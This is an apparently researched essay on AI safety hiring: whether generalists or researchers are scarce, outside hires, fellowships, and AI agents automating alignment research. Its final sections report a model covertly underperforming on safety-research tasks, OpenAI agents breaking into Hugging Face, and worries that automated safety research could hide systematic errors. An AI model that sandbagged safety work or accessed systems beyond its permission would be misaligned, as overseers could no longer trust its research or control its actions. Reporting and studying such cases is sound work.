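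Similarly, the people the two career-changers interviewed generally thought that there were plenty of keen junior generalists, but that the field lacked people with years of experience in management, operations, communications or policy. Żurek's review also found senior operations staff particularly scarce. According to the review, employers usually have to choose between juniors who care about AI safety and experienced people who don't.

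The divide between senior and junior people may therefore matter more than the one between researchers and generalists. If so, training young generalists, which the April paper emphasises, would help only after several years, unless juniors learn the work as quickly as the paper predicts. The shortage that MATS found may also be partly a shortage of generalists. Żurek reports that research managers are especially hard to find, and a good one can take over some of a senior researcher's supervision of juniors, though probably not the judgement about which experiments are worth running.

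### Why a post can stay empty

An employer might fail to fill a job for reasons other than a scarcity of suitable people. The two career-changers approached about 20 organisations and heard back from twelve. By the time they published, they had completed seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written answer. Most of the organisations did fieldbuilding or policy work, so the study provides little evidence about technical ones. But the interviewers asked how organisations choose people, which most other sources don't cover in any detail.

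Employers disagreed about what to look for. Some put commitment to the mission first, because they thought a new employee could learn about the field later. Others cared most about professional skill and thought that anyone willing to accept the pay and the uncertain career was probably committed enough. They also disagreed about whether a research manager needs a background close to research. Two employers could therefore look at the same 300 applications and disagree about whether anyone was qualified. The interviewers suspected that some employers also mistake unfamiliarity with the field for a lack of commitment, and so reject people who care a great deal but don't know the vocabulary.

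Most organisations in the study found people through personal connections, which makes open vacancies poor evidence of scarcity in two ways. If the best candidates usually get jobs through friends and former colleagues, the people who answer advertisements will be weaker than the full pool of candidates, and a shortage can look worse than it is. But referrals can also hide a shortage, because an organisation that can't fill a post publicly may hire someone it already knows, or give the work to a researcher who does it out of duty. One interviewee described operations staff with no background in operations whose work others had to correct. No vacancy would appear in that case, although the organisation needed someone else.

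AI tools have made job advertisements even less useful. Applications now take so little effort to write that an employer who receives hundreds can't assume that hundreds of people seriously want the job, and polished answers are weaker evidence that an applicant thinks clearly.

Low pay can also leave posts empty. In 80,000 Hours' *Operations management in high-impact organisations*, a manager at a Cambridge research centre explains that universities fix the salaries of project managers, who could earn more for similar work in business. A post at such a salary may attract no good candidates even when there are plenty of them. MATS also found some large organisations that had the capacity to grow but were prevented from hiring by internal rules on staff numbers.

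One leader in the career-changers' study, from a small, established research organisation, said that finding generalists wasn't among its main problems. A referral had solved its most recent difficulty in operations. By contrast, someone who matches candidates with employers said that about half the posts they filled in a year were close to operations. That shows steady demand, though these posts did not stay empty.

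The career-changers couldn't decide between four explanations for this. There might be a continuous shortage across the field, or employers, candidates and funders might have separate problems that look like one. Shortages might also be local and brief, with each organisation noticing one only when someone leaves and forgetting it after a referral. The fourth explanation, for which they had less evidence, was that the problem affects only certain posts, such as the head of operations at a young organisation. Records of how long vacancies stay open, how many candidates decline offers and what each job pays would help to distinguish between these explanations, but the studies rely on what employers remember and choose to report.

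### How independent the evidence is

In August 2025, before most of these studies appeared, Christopher Clay reported a strong consensus that non-research roles were more important to recruit for. Clay had spent about 30 hours on the question, mostly talking to people who worked in or around AI safety. They disagreed about which roles mattered most, and a few said the field still needed more researchers of the highest ability. Clay had also spent six months applying unsuccessfully to fellowships and was looking for collaborators to work on the problem.

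Clay's main figures came from a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, from which much of the AI safety field grew. The leaders rated leadership, policy expertise and media engagement as the most valuable skills to recruit, and Clay classed all of the top seven as management or communications. An experienced hiring manager objected that leadership and strategy, and knowledge of government, are neither management nor communications. If so, the survey gives little reason to hire programme managers in particular. It also covered causes other than AI, and the leaders rated how valuable skills were, not how hard they were to find.

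Żurek's review cites what appears to be the same survey and warns that it may not apply to AI safety. It also cites Clay, the MATS interviews and several of the April 2026 posts about generalists. Its figure of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellows matches the one Topaz and her co-authors gave, and a reader who sees both could easily mistake one estimate for two. Topaz, Ryan Kidd of MATS and both career-changers commented on the review before it was published.

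Żurek, who had been in AI safety for four months after entering through Astra's fieldbuilding track, warns in the review that most of the evidence comes from a few organisations that publish a lot, above all MATS and Coefficient Giving. Żurek found anecdotes but no systematic data showing that the field has too few leaders, and no solid evidence that it has too few founders, although the April authors count founders among the hardest people to find. Żurek found more direct reports that organisations struggle to hire grantmakers.

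The two MATS studies, the April post, Żurek and the career-changers together report just under a hundred conversations. Most of the interviewees are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how much the samples overlap. The career-changers say they learned of the April post only when they were finishing their own, so their study is the closest to an independent check. It gives stronger support to the claim that generalists find it hard to get into the field than to the claim that employers everywhere find it hard to hire them.

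### The operations shortage of 2018

Something very similar happened in 2018, when 80,000 Hours published an article calling operations management one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism. The article drew on a 2017 survey of leaders and advice from 12 people who had worked in operations, often as managers.

The survey gave only modest support to that title. 80,000 Hours reports that when leaders named the skills their own organisations needed most, operations scored 10, compared with 20 for researchers who can work on many topics, 15 for management and 9 for technical expertise in AI. Adding the leaders' views about the whole movement brought operations and technical AI expertise to a tie at 23. Leaders also put very high values on their recent hires, but the survey didn't separate operations staff from other hires.

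The rest of the case came from arguments people still make. Funding had risen suddenly, and several organisations were growing from about five people to more than 30, too many to manage informally. Operations work brought little recognition, and the movement attracted researchers and engineers more readily than organisers. 80,000 Hours also thought that outsiders who didn't share the movement's aims usually worked out badly in these jobs, except in areas such as accounting and law.

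Later in 2018, 80,000 Hours devoted part of a podcast, *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission*, to what the article had got wrong. In 2020 it added a note saying that the need had fallen. Partly because of the article, more people had become interested in operations, and employers were finding it easier to fill these posts with people from outside the movement. Several hiring rounds had succeeded, fewer posts were open, and competition for them had increased.

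The shortage then seems to have come back. According to the current version of the article, the growth in funding in 2021 and 2022 created a need for more operations staff. Around the start of 2022, someone asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether the bottleneck was worse than ever, and people who hired for these jobs gave very different answers. One who recruited for fully remote organisations had never noticed a shortage, even in 2018. Operations jobs there now regularly drew more than 100 applications, with about ten highly skilled candidates in each round. But a recruiter at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could easily think of more than ten organisations that were struggling to find good operations people.

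The first recruiter suspected that location explained the difference. Operations jobs in San Francisco or London paid relatively little given the cost of living, while a remote employer could offer a competitive salary almost anywhere. After reading the other answers, the recruiter accepted that many organisations probably did have a problem. Even so, the apparent shortage of people may partly be a shortage of people willing to move to Berkeley on a modest salary.

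Someone who read the 2018 article and spent two years preparing for operations work would have started applying just as competition increased, and might have done much better by waiting another two years. The April post predicts a large rise in funding, much like the one that seems to have revived the earlier shortage. But the post and the new training programmes are also encouraging more people to become generalists, as the 2018 article did. Whether generalists are scarce in 2028 will depend largely on whether funding grows faster than the number of generalists.

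## Whether outsiders or retrained researchers can fill generalist posts

How long a shortage of generalists lasts depends on how quickly new people can become good enough to hire. Besides training beginners, employers could recruit experienced managers from other fields or retrain AI safety researchers. If an outside manager can learn what the job requires in a few weeks, there are plenty of potential candidates, and the shortage comes mostly from employers' hiring rules, so employers could end it within months by changing them. If learning the field takes much longer and many people fail at it, employers have good reason to be selective, and the shortage will last until somebody trains more people.

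Failed attempts widen the difference in how long it takes to fill a post. Suppose an outsider needs six months to learn the field, half never manage it, and the employer can't tell until the six months are over. The employer will then need two attempts on average, or a year, to get a programme manager it trusts. If instead nine in ten succeed within three weeks, the average wait is less than a month. These figures are invented, but people who do this work disagree by about that much.

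### How long it takes to learn the field

A commenter who does soft ops at a think tank covering dozens of policy areas objected that the April post put too much weight on familiarity with AI safety. The commenter argued that a really good manager can learn enough about a new field in two or three weeks, but that management is much harder to teach.

Agustín Covarrubias, who co-wrote the post, replied that it depends on how much the employee has to decide alone. A programme manager at a small organisation makes strategic decisions almost every week, and people who don't understand the field well tend to get them wrong. Covarrubias had seen a few organisations hire outsiders successfully, and suspected that many soft ops jobs at larger ones such as Coefficient Giving were specialised enough to suit them. But Covarrubias thought most of the current demand was for people who can take on more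 responsibility. Newcomers also tend to start with badly mistaken ideas about the field's priorities. They can need months to learn enough for the core work, and often never do, which makes hiring them expensive and risky.

Another commenter replied that the manager of a training course, for example, can hire an expert to write the content, and doesn't need to be an expert to look after the schedule, staff, budget and quality. The commenter accepted that research managers are the most likely to need a technical background, but thought that small organisations could share other specialists part-time. Paul Davidson, who had worked for 18 years as an engineer and as a programme and product leader, argued that generalists can start with a broad, shallow understanding, deepen it where necessary and rely on experts for the rest. Davidson was looking for work in AI safety and had been studying it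 for little more than a month, so his argument was a prediction.

The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. After three weeks, a good manager from outside the field might run a course's budget well but have little idea whether the course is worth running. A founder can make the strategic decisions and leave the rest to the manager, but that takes time, and a small organisation may be hiring because its founder has none to spare.

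Dividing the work this way also limits the outsider's career. A former head of AI Safety Australia and New Zealand, who admitted having little management experience, doubted that anyone could learn the field in weeks without a lot of individual mentoring, and thought that employers who hire people without a grasp of strategy have to severely limit their promotion. That might suit an accountant, but few ambitious managers would accept it. One experienced professional reports that people encouraged them to apply to organisations in the field, but that a hiring manager then more or less ruled out any part in the biggest strategic decisions.

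Two career-changers interviewed employers for a 2026 study and found them more optimistic. Several said a competent senior professional could learn enough about the field for most generalist jobs in weeks, but that professional judgement and outside contacts take years to build. One organisation hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to manage its relations with other institutions. The new employee learned enough within weeks and made the organisation much more efficient. The interviewee who had done the most hiring said the best sign of a good operations candidate was experience at nonprofits, which have similar funding cycles and legal obligations.

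Other organisations have had different experiences. Apollo Research's people and operations manager worked in consulting, online retail and Singapore's public service before joining the field, according to the announcement of a 2026 panel, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. But a commenter who mostly ran educational programmes wrote on the LessWrong copy of Topaz and colleagues' post that they had struggled with outside hires because context mattered a lot. Their organisation began recruiting volunteers who had proved that they got things done, set up volunteer days to find more, and trained its own facilitators before running a course. Nobody seems to have compared outside and inside hires systematically, and employers are probably more likely to talk about an outsider who did very well or very badly.

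Employers can also shorten the time it takes to learn the job. One interviewee had joined a six-year-old organisation that had no record of how it had made its decisions, and had to track down former staff to piece together the history. Even an experienced newcomer will take months to understand such an organisation. Writing down past decisions and the reasons for them would cost much less than a training programme and would help every later hire, though it wouldn't give an outsider good judgement about AI safety.

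### Experienced people who tried to get in

In a follow-up, the two career-changers interviewed 25 more people. Eighteen were experienced professionals trying to enter AI safety, and seven led organisations or worked on matching people with jobs. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience, in fields such as law, government, consulting and healthcare. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated career change they had made.

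Their accounts suggest that employers often reject outsiders without finding out whether they could do the work. Five people involved in hiring described judging candidates' commitment by signs such as the events they had attended, the programmes they had joined and how well they knew the community's vocabulary. Three organisations had trouble judging credentials from outside the field, and nine candidates didn't know what employers wanted to see. One candidate with a decade in product management was advised to show initiative by building something, but nobody could say what sort of project would count. A reader with over 20 years in public health, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former officials were too rigid for AI safety. The reader pointed out that public health workers constantly make decisions with too little information.

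Candidates also described organisations that would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. A reader who had worked in regulated finance said that firms there accept an occasional bad hire and worry more about unfilled posts. AI safety organisations may have better reasons for caution. A commenter on Christopher Clay's 2025 post argued that poor operations work could do an organisation real damage, whereas a weak research project mostly wastes a mentor's time. Clay had heard the same from employers reluctant to hire inexperienced operations staff.

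CVs don't reliably show who can fill a generalist post. One hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 applicants per round who looked ready for the next stage. At another organisation, however, people with impressive records in operations did surprisingly badly in work trials, in which they did a sample of the job. Someone whose background seemed less relevant excelled by setting priorities well and showing independent judgement. This suggests that long experience is less reliable evidence of competence than outsiders hope, and that employers who reject people based on their CVs will miss some of the best candidates.

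The study is better evidence that outsiders find the process bewildering than that employers are wrong to reject them. Most of the professionals came forward after the first article, which was about how hard it is to get in, so frustrated candidates are probably overrepresented. The authors were trying to make the same move. The analysis didn't separate people who had found jobs from those still looking. Employers, for their part, rarely learn how the people they rejected would have done.

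The best evidence that employers overlook good people comes from the experienced hiring manager who disputed Clay's reading of a survey of effective altruism leaders. The manager easily remembered four hires who had shown fewer of the usual signs of commitment, and thought the team might well have passed over two or three of them if the person reading their applications hadn't recognised what made them stand out. Unlike a rejected candidate, the manager had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

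Seven of the 18 professionals had reached a point where putting more effort into moving into AI safety no longer felt sustainable, and five had started projects of their own. But in *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background*, a former school principal describes moving into a full-time AI safety job over about a year. That year included finding a job as well as learning about the field, so it doesn't mean that acquiring context takes a year, though the delay for the employer is the same either way.

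### Researchers who become managers

Researchers who move into management already know the field, but Clay objected that many of them end up using their second-best skill. Clay guessed that someone at the 94th percentile in research, who would just miss a fellowship place, might well be at the 99th in government work or advocacy. Fellowships turn that person away, and the job later goes to a stronger researcher who is less suited to it.

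Clay imagined two applicants for a senior job managing people. One did MATS, became a researcher and was later promoted to research manager. The other earned an MBA, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay thought many employers would see the first as more committed because of MATS, even though MATS is a normal step in a research career.

The experienced hiring manager would also have chosen the researcher, but for a different reason. The manager had trained researchers to be "adequate" managers of people, but didn't think the MBA could gain enough technical understanding to set good priorities. A mathematics researcher who used to be a civil servant agreed. In this person's experience, technical people can learn to lead on the job, by gradually taking on more responsibility and getting feedback. The mathematician had also once taught maths to non-technical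 people at an effective altruism organisation, and all of them dropped out.

The hiring manager's argument is strong for jobs that involve choosing between research projects, but weaker for most other generalist jobs. A recruiter or events manager rarely needs advanced maths, and the context Covarrubias describes is mainly an understanding of the field's priorities. A good manager who failed one maths class may still be able to learn those priorities. An adequate manager may also be much worse than an excellent one, so Clay could be right that the field turned away someone better.

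Researchers can learn to manage, but many organisations don't teach them. In the career-changers' first study, one interviewee described former researchers who had used outside courses and AI tools to learn to lead people. Joe Hajj, one of the residents in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, interviewed more than ten managers in the field. He reports that new managers typically get no training and learn by trial and error. He is piloting workshops for them. If lack of training is the main problem, a few workshops and a good mentor might improve the supply of managers faster than recruiting outsiders would.

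Retraining a researcher also means losing some research, and how much depends on who moves. Making a senior researcher an operations director would worsen the shortage of supervisors that MATS found, but putting one in charge of research managers might ease it. Moving a mid-level researcher with a talent for organisation would lose much less research, especially if the April paper is right that additional researchers outside the top tenth bring smaller returns. Such researchers resemble the Amplifiers in MATS's 2024 study.

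Few researchers move into generalist work early on. Topaz and colleagues say that fellows from research programmes have rarely gone into other kinds of work, and that the programmes are better at turning undecided people into researchers than at producing researchers who are open to other careers.

### Which posts each group could fill

Much of the disagreement disappears when each job is considered separately. The table is a judgement based on these arguments and cases, because nobody has measured how well outsiders and former researchers perform in each role.

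| Post | What is slowest to learn | Most promising candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Accountant, lawyer or human resources manager | The profession | Outsiders |
| Specialised programme role at a large organisation | Management | Outsiders with colleagues who know the field |
| Senior role dealing with government or industry | Professional judgement and contacts | Experienced outsiders |
| Programme manager at a small fieldbuilding organisation | The field's priorities | People already in the field, or outsiders with months of mentoring |
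| Research manager | Judgement about research | Researchers who want to manage |

The last two are the most contested. One employer in the first study thought a strong project manager with no background close to research would struggle as a research manager. Another said such a person could pick up the context in weeks and that seniority mattered more. Which of them is right may depend on whether the research manager helps decide which experiments to run or mainly keeps projects on schedule.

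A shortage in the first three posts should be fairly brief if employers advertise widely, offer reasonable pay and judge candidates by their work. The shortage that Topaz and her co-authors describe is mostly in the fourth post, where it could last for years if small organisations keep multiplying and nobody has time to mentor newcomers.

### The Generator Residency

The Generator Residency, which Kairos and Constellation announced in the April post, ran in Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026, with a stipend of $6,000 a month plus housing and travel. Residents were to spend the first few weeks meeting people in the field and refining project proposals, then carry out the projects alone or in groups. They had project budgets and mentors from organisations such as Redwood Research and METR, and some could continue for another three months. The design gives junior people a way to learn about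 the field and completed work to show employers, both of which the April post said they lacked.

The organisers accepted 27 residents, fewer than one in 50 applicants. Several worked in the kinds of jobs that employers say are hard to fill. One was chief of staff to the head of the Constellation team that runs events and hosts visitors, and another worked on recruiting and strategy at METR. Others created their own programmes. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton organised Lateral Workshop, a three-day event for experienced professionals considering a move into AI safety.

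The organisers hoped to place most of the residents who wanted jobs in full-time roles by August 2027, 12 months after the programme ended. Neither their account of the residents' projects nor Kairos (2026), which announced the organisation's new funding, gives placement figures. Kairos had already decided to continue, and in September it advertised on the effective altruism *Opportunities Board* for a Head of Generator, at $140,000 a year, to run each round from recruiting to placement.

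Even a high placement rate would be hard to interpret, because people who beat more than 1,400 other applicants might have found jobs anyway. A fairer test would compare them with applicants who only just missed a place, but the groups would be small. If 15 of 20 residents found jobs and 10 of 20 near misses did, the difference could easily be chance. Several residents also spent the summer on projects for Kairos or Constellation, and a job with either would be weaker evidence of demand than one at an organisation that hadn't helped to run the programme. It would be most useful to know whether employers still trusted these people with important decisions a year later.

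It isn't clear how inexperienced the residents were. *AI Safety Needs Generalists* describes the residency as a way into the field for early-career generalists, but Gen Stream, a London programme that early-career generalists started because they had struggled to enter the field, calls the residency a mid-to-late-stage programme. The cohort seems to have been mixed. It included the co-president of Stanford's AI safety group, who presumably already knew a good deal about the field, and someone who advised founders and had a network among Bay Area startups. If most residents already knew the field well, their success would be weak evidence of how fast a newcomer can learn it.

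Kairos has some evidence that beginners now become useful quickly. It used to estimate that the most promising people in its programmes took one to three years to have an impact, and now estimates about five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, which leads people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. But the estimate covers only the strongest participants, roughly the top tenth in SPAR, which mainly trains researchers. Unless operational judgement develops about as quickly as research skill, the estimate doesn't support the April publication's view that juniors can learn fast in generalist posts.

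Bryan Sukidi has been building Talent Commons, another project from the residency, which might help employers notice people they would otherwise miss. It is a database in which organisations share information about their applicants and programme participants, with those people's consent. Kairos wants it to become the usual place to look for candidates. Other employers could then notice an outsider who did well in one organisation's work test, so that person wouldn't have to start again with each application. But people who have been through several AI safety programmes will have much fuller records, so employers who search the database could easily choose the same insiders as before.

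## What one more researcher adds, and how automation changes it

When a researcher moves into a generalist job, the field loses the research that person would have done. The April post claims that additional researchers bring diminishing returns, especially outside the top tenth, and that AI may take over safety research before most other work. Both claims suggest that the loss would often be small. But the first depends heavily on which researcher the field gains or loses, and the best evidence for the second covers only research that a benchmark can score.

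### The average, the marginal and the exceptional researcher

Scientific output is very unequal. In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), Ernest O'Boyle and Herman Aguinis studied more than 600,000 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes, and found that a power law usually described their performance better than a bell curve. They measured researchers' performance by counting papers in leading journals over about a decade, and found that a small number of researchers had a great many papers while most had very few.

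The simplest power-law model, the Pareto distribution, shows what this could mean for hiring. In it, the top fraction p of researchers produces a share p^(1−1/α) of all output, where a lower α means more inequality. Suppose the top tenth of AI safety researchers produce half of the field's research. Then α is about 1.43, and individual researchers compare with the mean as follows:

| Researcher | Output as a multiple of the mean |
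|---|---|
| Average member of the top 1% | 25 |
| Average member of the top 10% | 5 |
| Median researcher | 0.49 |
| Least productive researcher | 0.30 |

If employers always hired the best person available, the next researcher would add less than a third of what the average researcher does. A funder who divided the field's achievements by its headcount would therefore greatly overestimate the value of expanding it. But losing one exceptional researcher could harm the field as much as losing dozens of marginal ones.

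The figure of one half is an assumption, and paper counts are a poor basis for a better one. Senior scientists put their names on their students' papers, and early success brings money and collaborators, so the counts partly measure position and luck. Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) objected that O'Boyle and Aguinis had chosen measures that tend to produce lopsided results, such as counts that can't fall below zero. Some work valued in AI safety also never becomes a journal paper, and a highly cited paper can be worthless for safety. Impact might well be distributed more unequally than papers. The research gives good reason to expect large differences between people, but not to draw a line at the top tenth.

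It's also unclear which group the top tenth is measured against. Many research fellowships reject nearly all their applicants, so someone could be well outside the top tenth of working researchers and still be among the best few percent of people trying to become researchers.

The distinction can guide hiring only if employers can recognise the top tenth in advance, and researchers often disagree about quality. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from the AI company Anthropic, asked ten AI safety researchers to score proposals for research projects. When the raters worked alone, their preferences matched those of other raters only 53% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. An AI model had written all the proposals, which may have made them unusually similar, and employers have more to go on than one proposal. Still, they probably turn away some people who would have been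 excellent.

This uncertainty raises the expected value of a marginal hire. In the example, someone with a 2% chance of performing like an average member of the top 1% adds half a mean researcher's expected output through that chance alone. Beginners' prospects are usually more uncertain than those of people with ten years of published work, so trying out one more beginner can be worth more than the median result suggests. The same is true of potential founders, whose results probably vary at least as much.

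Returns can also fall because the easy discoveries run out. For example, OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) reports that doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Nobody seems to have made a similar estimate for AI safety. Bergal favours capacity-building, but says in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* that the opportunities to fund technical safety research look significantly better than they did in 2021, which is some evidence against a decline. A larger field can have better opportunities and still get less from each additional person, but Bergal's impression suggests that good projects are unlikely to have run out.

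### Juniors without supervisors

In its latest interviews, MATS found a shortage of senior researchers, which is another reason one more junior might add little. Suppose a junior researcher produces one unit of useful work a year with a good supervisor and 0.1 without one. Suppose also that a senior researcher produces two units a year alone and can supervise up to three juniors, but loses 0.2 units of their own work for each.

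While some senior researcher can still take on a junior, one more junior adds 0.8 units, because the junior produces 1 unit and the supervisor produces 0.2 less. Once every senior researcher has three juniors, the next junior adds only 0.1 units. One more senior researcher then adds 4.1 units, of which 1.4 come from their own work and 2.7 from supervising three juniors who had no supervisor. If no juniors had been waiting for a supervisor, the new senior researcher would have added only 2 units.

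The shortage of supervisors therefore cuts the value of a junior researcher by seven-eighths and doubles the value of a senior one. An employer who saw only that new juniors achieved little might conclude that the field had enough researchers, even though it most needed another senior one. We should expect low returns to additional juniors if either the April argument for generalists or MATS's findings are right, so low returns don't show which is right.

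Beginners in fellowships can need a lot of supervision. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports about 120 fellows and 100 mentors per cohort. At that ratio, training another 100 fellows would take more than 80 new mentors, though many mentors have other jobs and could perhaps take on more fellows.

Junior researchers can also do valuable work when an experienced one helps them. Hasan Baig, who led the study of proposals, worked with Anthropic staff as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), one of the main experiments on whether AI can do safety research, also had a lead author who was a fellow working with Anthropic staff. These are conspicuous successes from a selective programme, so they are weak evidence of what a typical fellow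 adds.

Junior researchers also become senior ones, and in this field that may not take long. The 28 "experienced" researchers whom Chen and colleagues recruited had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years, and Baig's raters had between six months and four years of experience. Some of the people whom employers now turn away for lack of supervisors could be supervising others by 2029. How much that matters depends on whether the field still needs human researchers by then.

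### The dispute over whether research matters most

Commenters on Bergal's post disagreed about this. One guessed that perhaps half of the people who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never match the best AI systems at AI research. This commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by about 2028, and would already give less priority to recruiting complete beginners.

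Another commenter replied that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research, and most of it by helping others understand AI, what is at stake and how to reduce the danger. The commenter also saw great promise in tools that might help countries, companies or politicians coordinate. They thought most current alignment work was useless, as most work in any field is, and that more technical work was unlikely to make a big difference, although a few neglected approaches deserved substantial investment.

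They also doubted that beginners would fall so far behind even in research, because people don't need five years of experience to contribute and AI models can fill gaps in their knowledge. The first commenter conceded that the argument applied much less to policy and communications, but thought newcomers who couldn't contribute to research would struggle to find mentors and collaborators, who would gain nothing from working with them. The commenter added that these newcomers' jobs might consist of managing AI agents, which another agent could soon do instead.

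Neither offered data, and the dispute doesn't clearly favour generalists. If impact comes mainly from explaining AI risk and building tools for coordination, the field may need writers, advocates and engineers more than recruiters or programme managers. People who explain the risks also need evidence from research. An official deciding whether to restrict a dangerous model, for example, needs somebody to have tested it. Giving all the credit to whoever briefs the official would repeat the mistake of crediting one input with what two produce together.

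The first commenter's argument weakens the case for much fieldbuilding. Most fellowships train researchers. If half of their participants will only ever do research that an AI could do better, placement figures overstate what the people who run those programmes achieve. They could respond by training people for other work, as the April authors recommend, but existing fieldbuilders can't assume that automation makes their own jobs more valuable.

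Some researchers think the field's central problem is still technical. At the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit with eight staff, a small group of mathematicians is looking for a mathematical way to predict what an AI system will do. Antena 3's *Un geniu al fizicii lucrează la formula care ar putea opri apocalipsa*, a Romanian account of a *New York Times* article, reports that Mike Winer gave up a promising physics career in 2024 to join them. Winer considers this the last really important mathematical problem of his career, and thinks AI is advancing much faster than he expected.

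If nobody knows how to make very capable AI safe, managing existing projects better may not be enough. A solution would also be unusually valuable because every AI company could use it once one group had found it. But this is mainly an argument for exceptional researchers. Even if eight people with rare mathematical ability could solve the problem, the next eight hires at a typical safety organisation might not bring a solution closer.

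Beth Barnes of METR called the lack of researchers the biggest limit on AI safety research. OpenAI's staffing decisions also suggest that more researchers can still be useful, because the company had good access to AI agents and still chose to add people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the time its staff spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, a larger absolute increase than in any other major area of its research. The company hired new people and moved existing researchers into this work, and the growth sped up after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. But OpenAI may also have wanted to show critics that it was responding to the break-in, and its needs differ from those of a small nonprofit.

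### AI agents as alignment researchers

Chen and colleagues gave AI agents a well-defined kind of safety research: finding training methods that stop a model from misbehaving in a particular way. The ten kinds of misbehaviour they chose included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and answering harmful requests disguised to get past safeguards. For each, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, proposed a method, and used it to train a small AI model for about half an hour on one graphics processor.

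A separate system then tested the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. On each, it measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the training had closed:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (perfect score − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions. A method therefore scored zero overall if performance on even one benchmark did not improve, which made it harder to succeed by exploiting the quirks of a single test. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

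The agents reduced all ten kinds of misbehaviour. Their best methods also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had not seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea for the same benchmarks. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, and one human idea up to $1,200. The agents' figure excludes the graphics processors they needed to test their methods.

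The comparison favoured the agents because they could learn from failures. Humans submitted an idea without testing it, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. That probably reflects the difficulty of getting a method right first time more than the people's ability. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as a direct contest, and acknowledge that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

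A second experiment gives more direct evidence of what a human researcher adds. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups performed about equally well. This suggests that an additional experienced person proposing where to start would have added little. It doesn't show that human ideas are useless, because both sets of agents had read research by humans.

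They also tested whether an AI model could help align a more capable one. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways of creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. The best one raised the early version's score on a combined measure of the ten problems to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The test covered only those ten problems, and the early version had already received some relevant training.

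People still had to decide which misbehaviour mattered and find or build tests for it. If a problem was new or very rare, the agents would have had no clear target. They could try hundreds of methods only because each took half an hour, but some dangerous behaviour may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than AI's general capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

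Some research has no reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, argues that AI agents, even ones trying to help, could produce convincing safety research with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then wrongly conclude that its next model was safe, which would be worse than knowing that the research had failed. Agents also don't always try equally hard. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the blogger thezvi reports OpenAI's finding that one model met about 10% of the hidden requirements on coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities work.

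OpenAI's data cover a wider range of research than the Chen experiment, most of it unrelated to safety. Between March and October 2026, the share of tasks its agents could complete alone rose from 23% to 46% for those that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved. The results varied enormously by type of work:

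| Work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Creating environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

The rates for communication, analysis and infrastructure come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The article also reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

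Even so, OpenAI's researchers value the agents highly. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian account of the same data, agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team. The question was hypothetical and didn't specify which colleagues they would lose. But if researchers really would make that trade, agents are already a serious alternative to hiring another junior.

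### Judgement about which research to do

OpenAI staff were less impressed by the agents' judgement. Safety researchers there said people came up with all the main ideas in their work on the company's latest models, though AI helped carry them out. Staff thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions. One researcher who works on the early stages of training agreed, but wasn't at all sure this would last long.

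*TASTE* tested this kind of judgement in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as why a model that resists known attacks in testing still falls for new ones. Four of the ten human raters scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Some disagreements were substantive, and others came from misreading the proposal.

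After discussion, judgements that the raters were strongly confident in matched other raters' preferences 68% of the time, up from the initial 53%. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimated that human researchers agreed with the chosen answer on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did about as well as chance.

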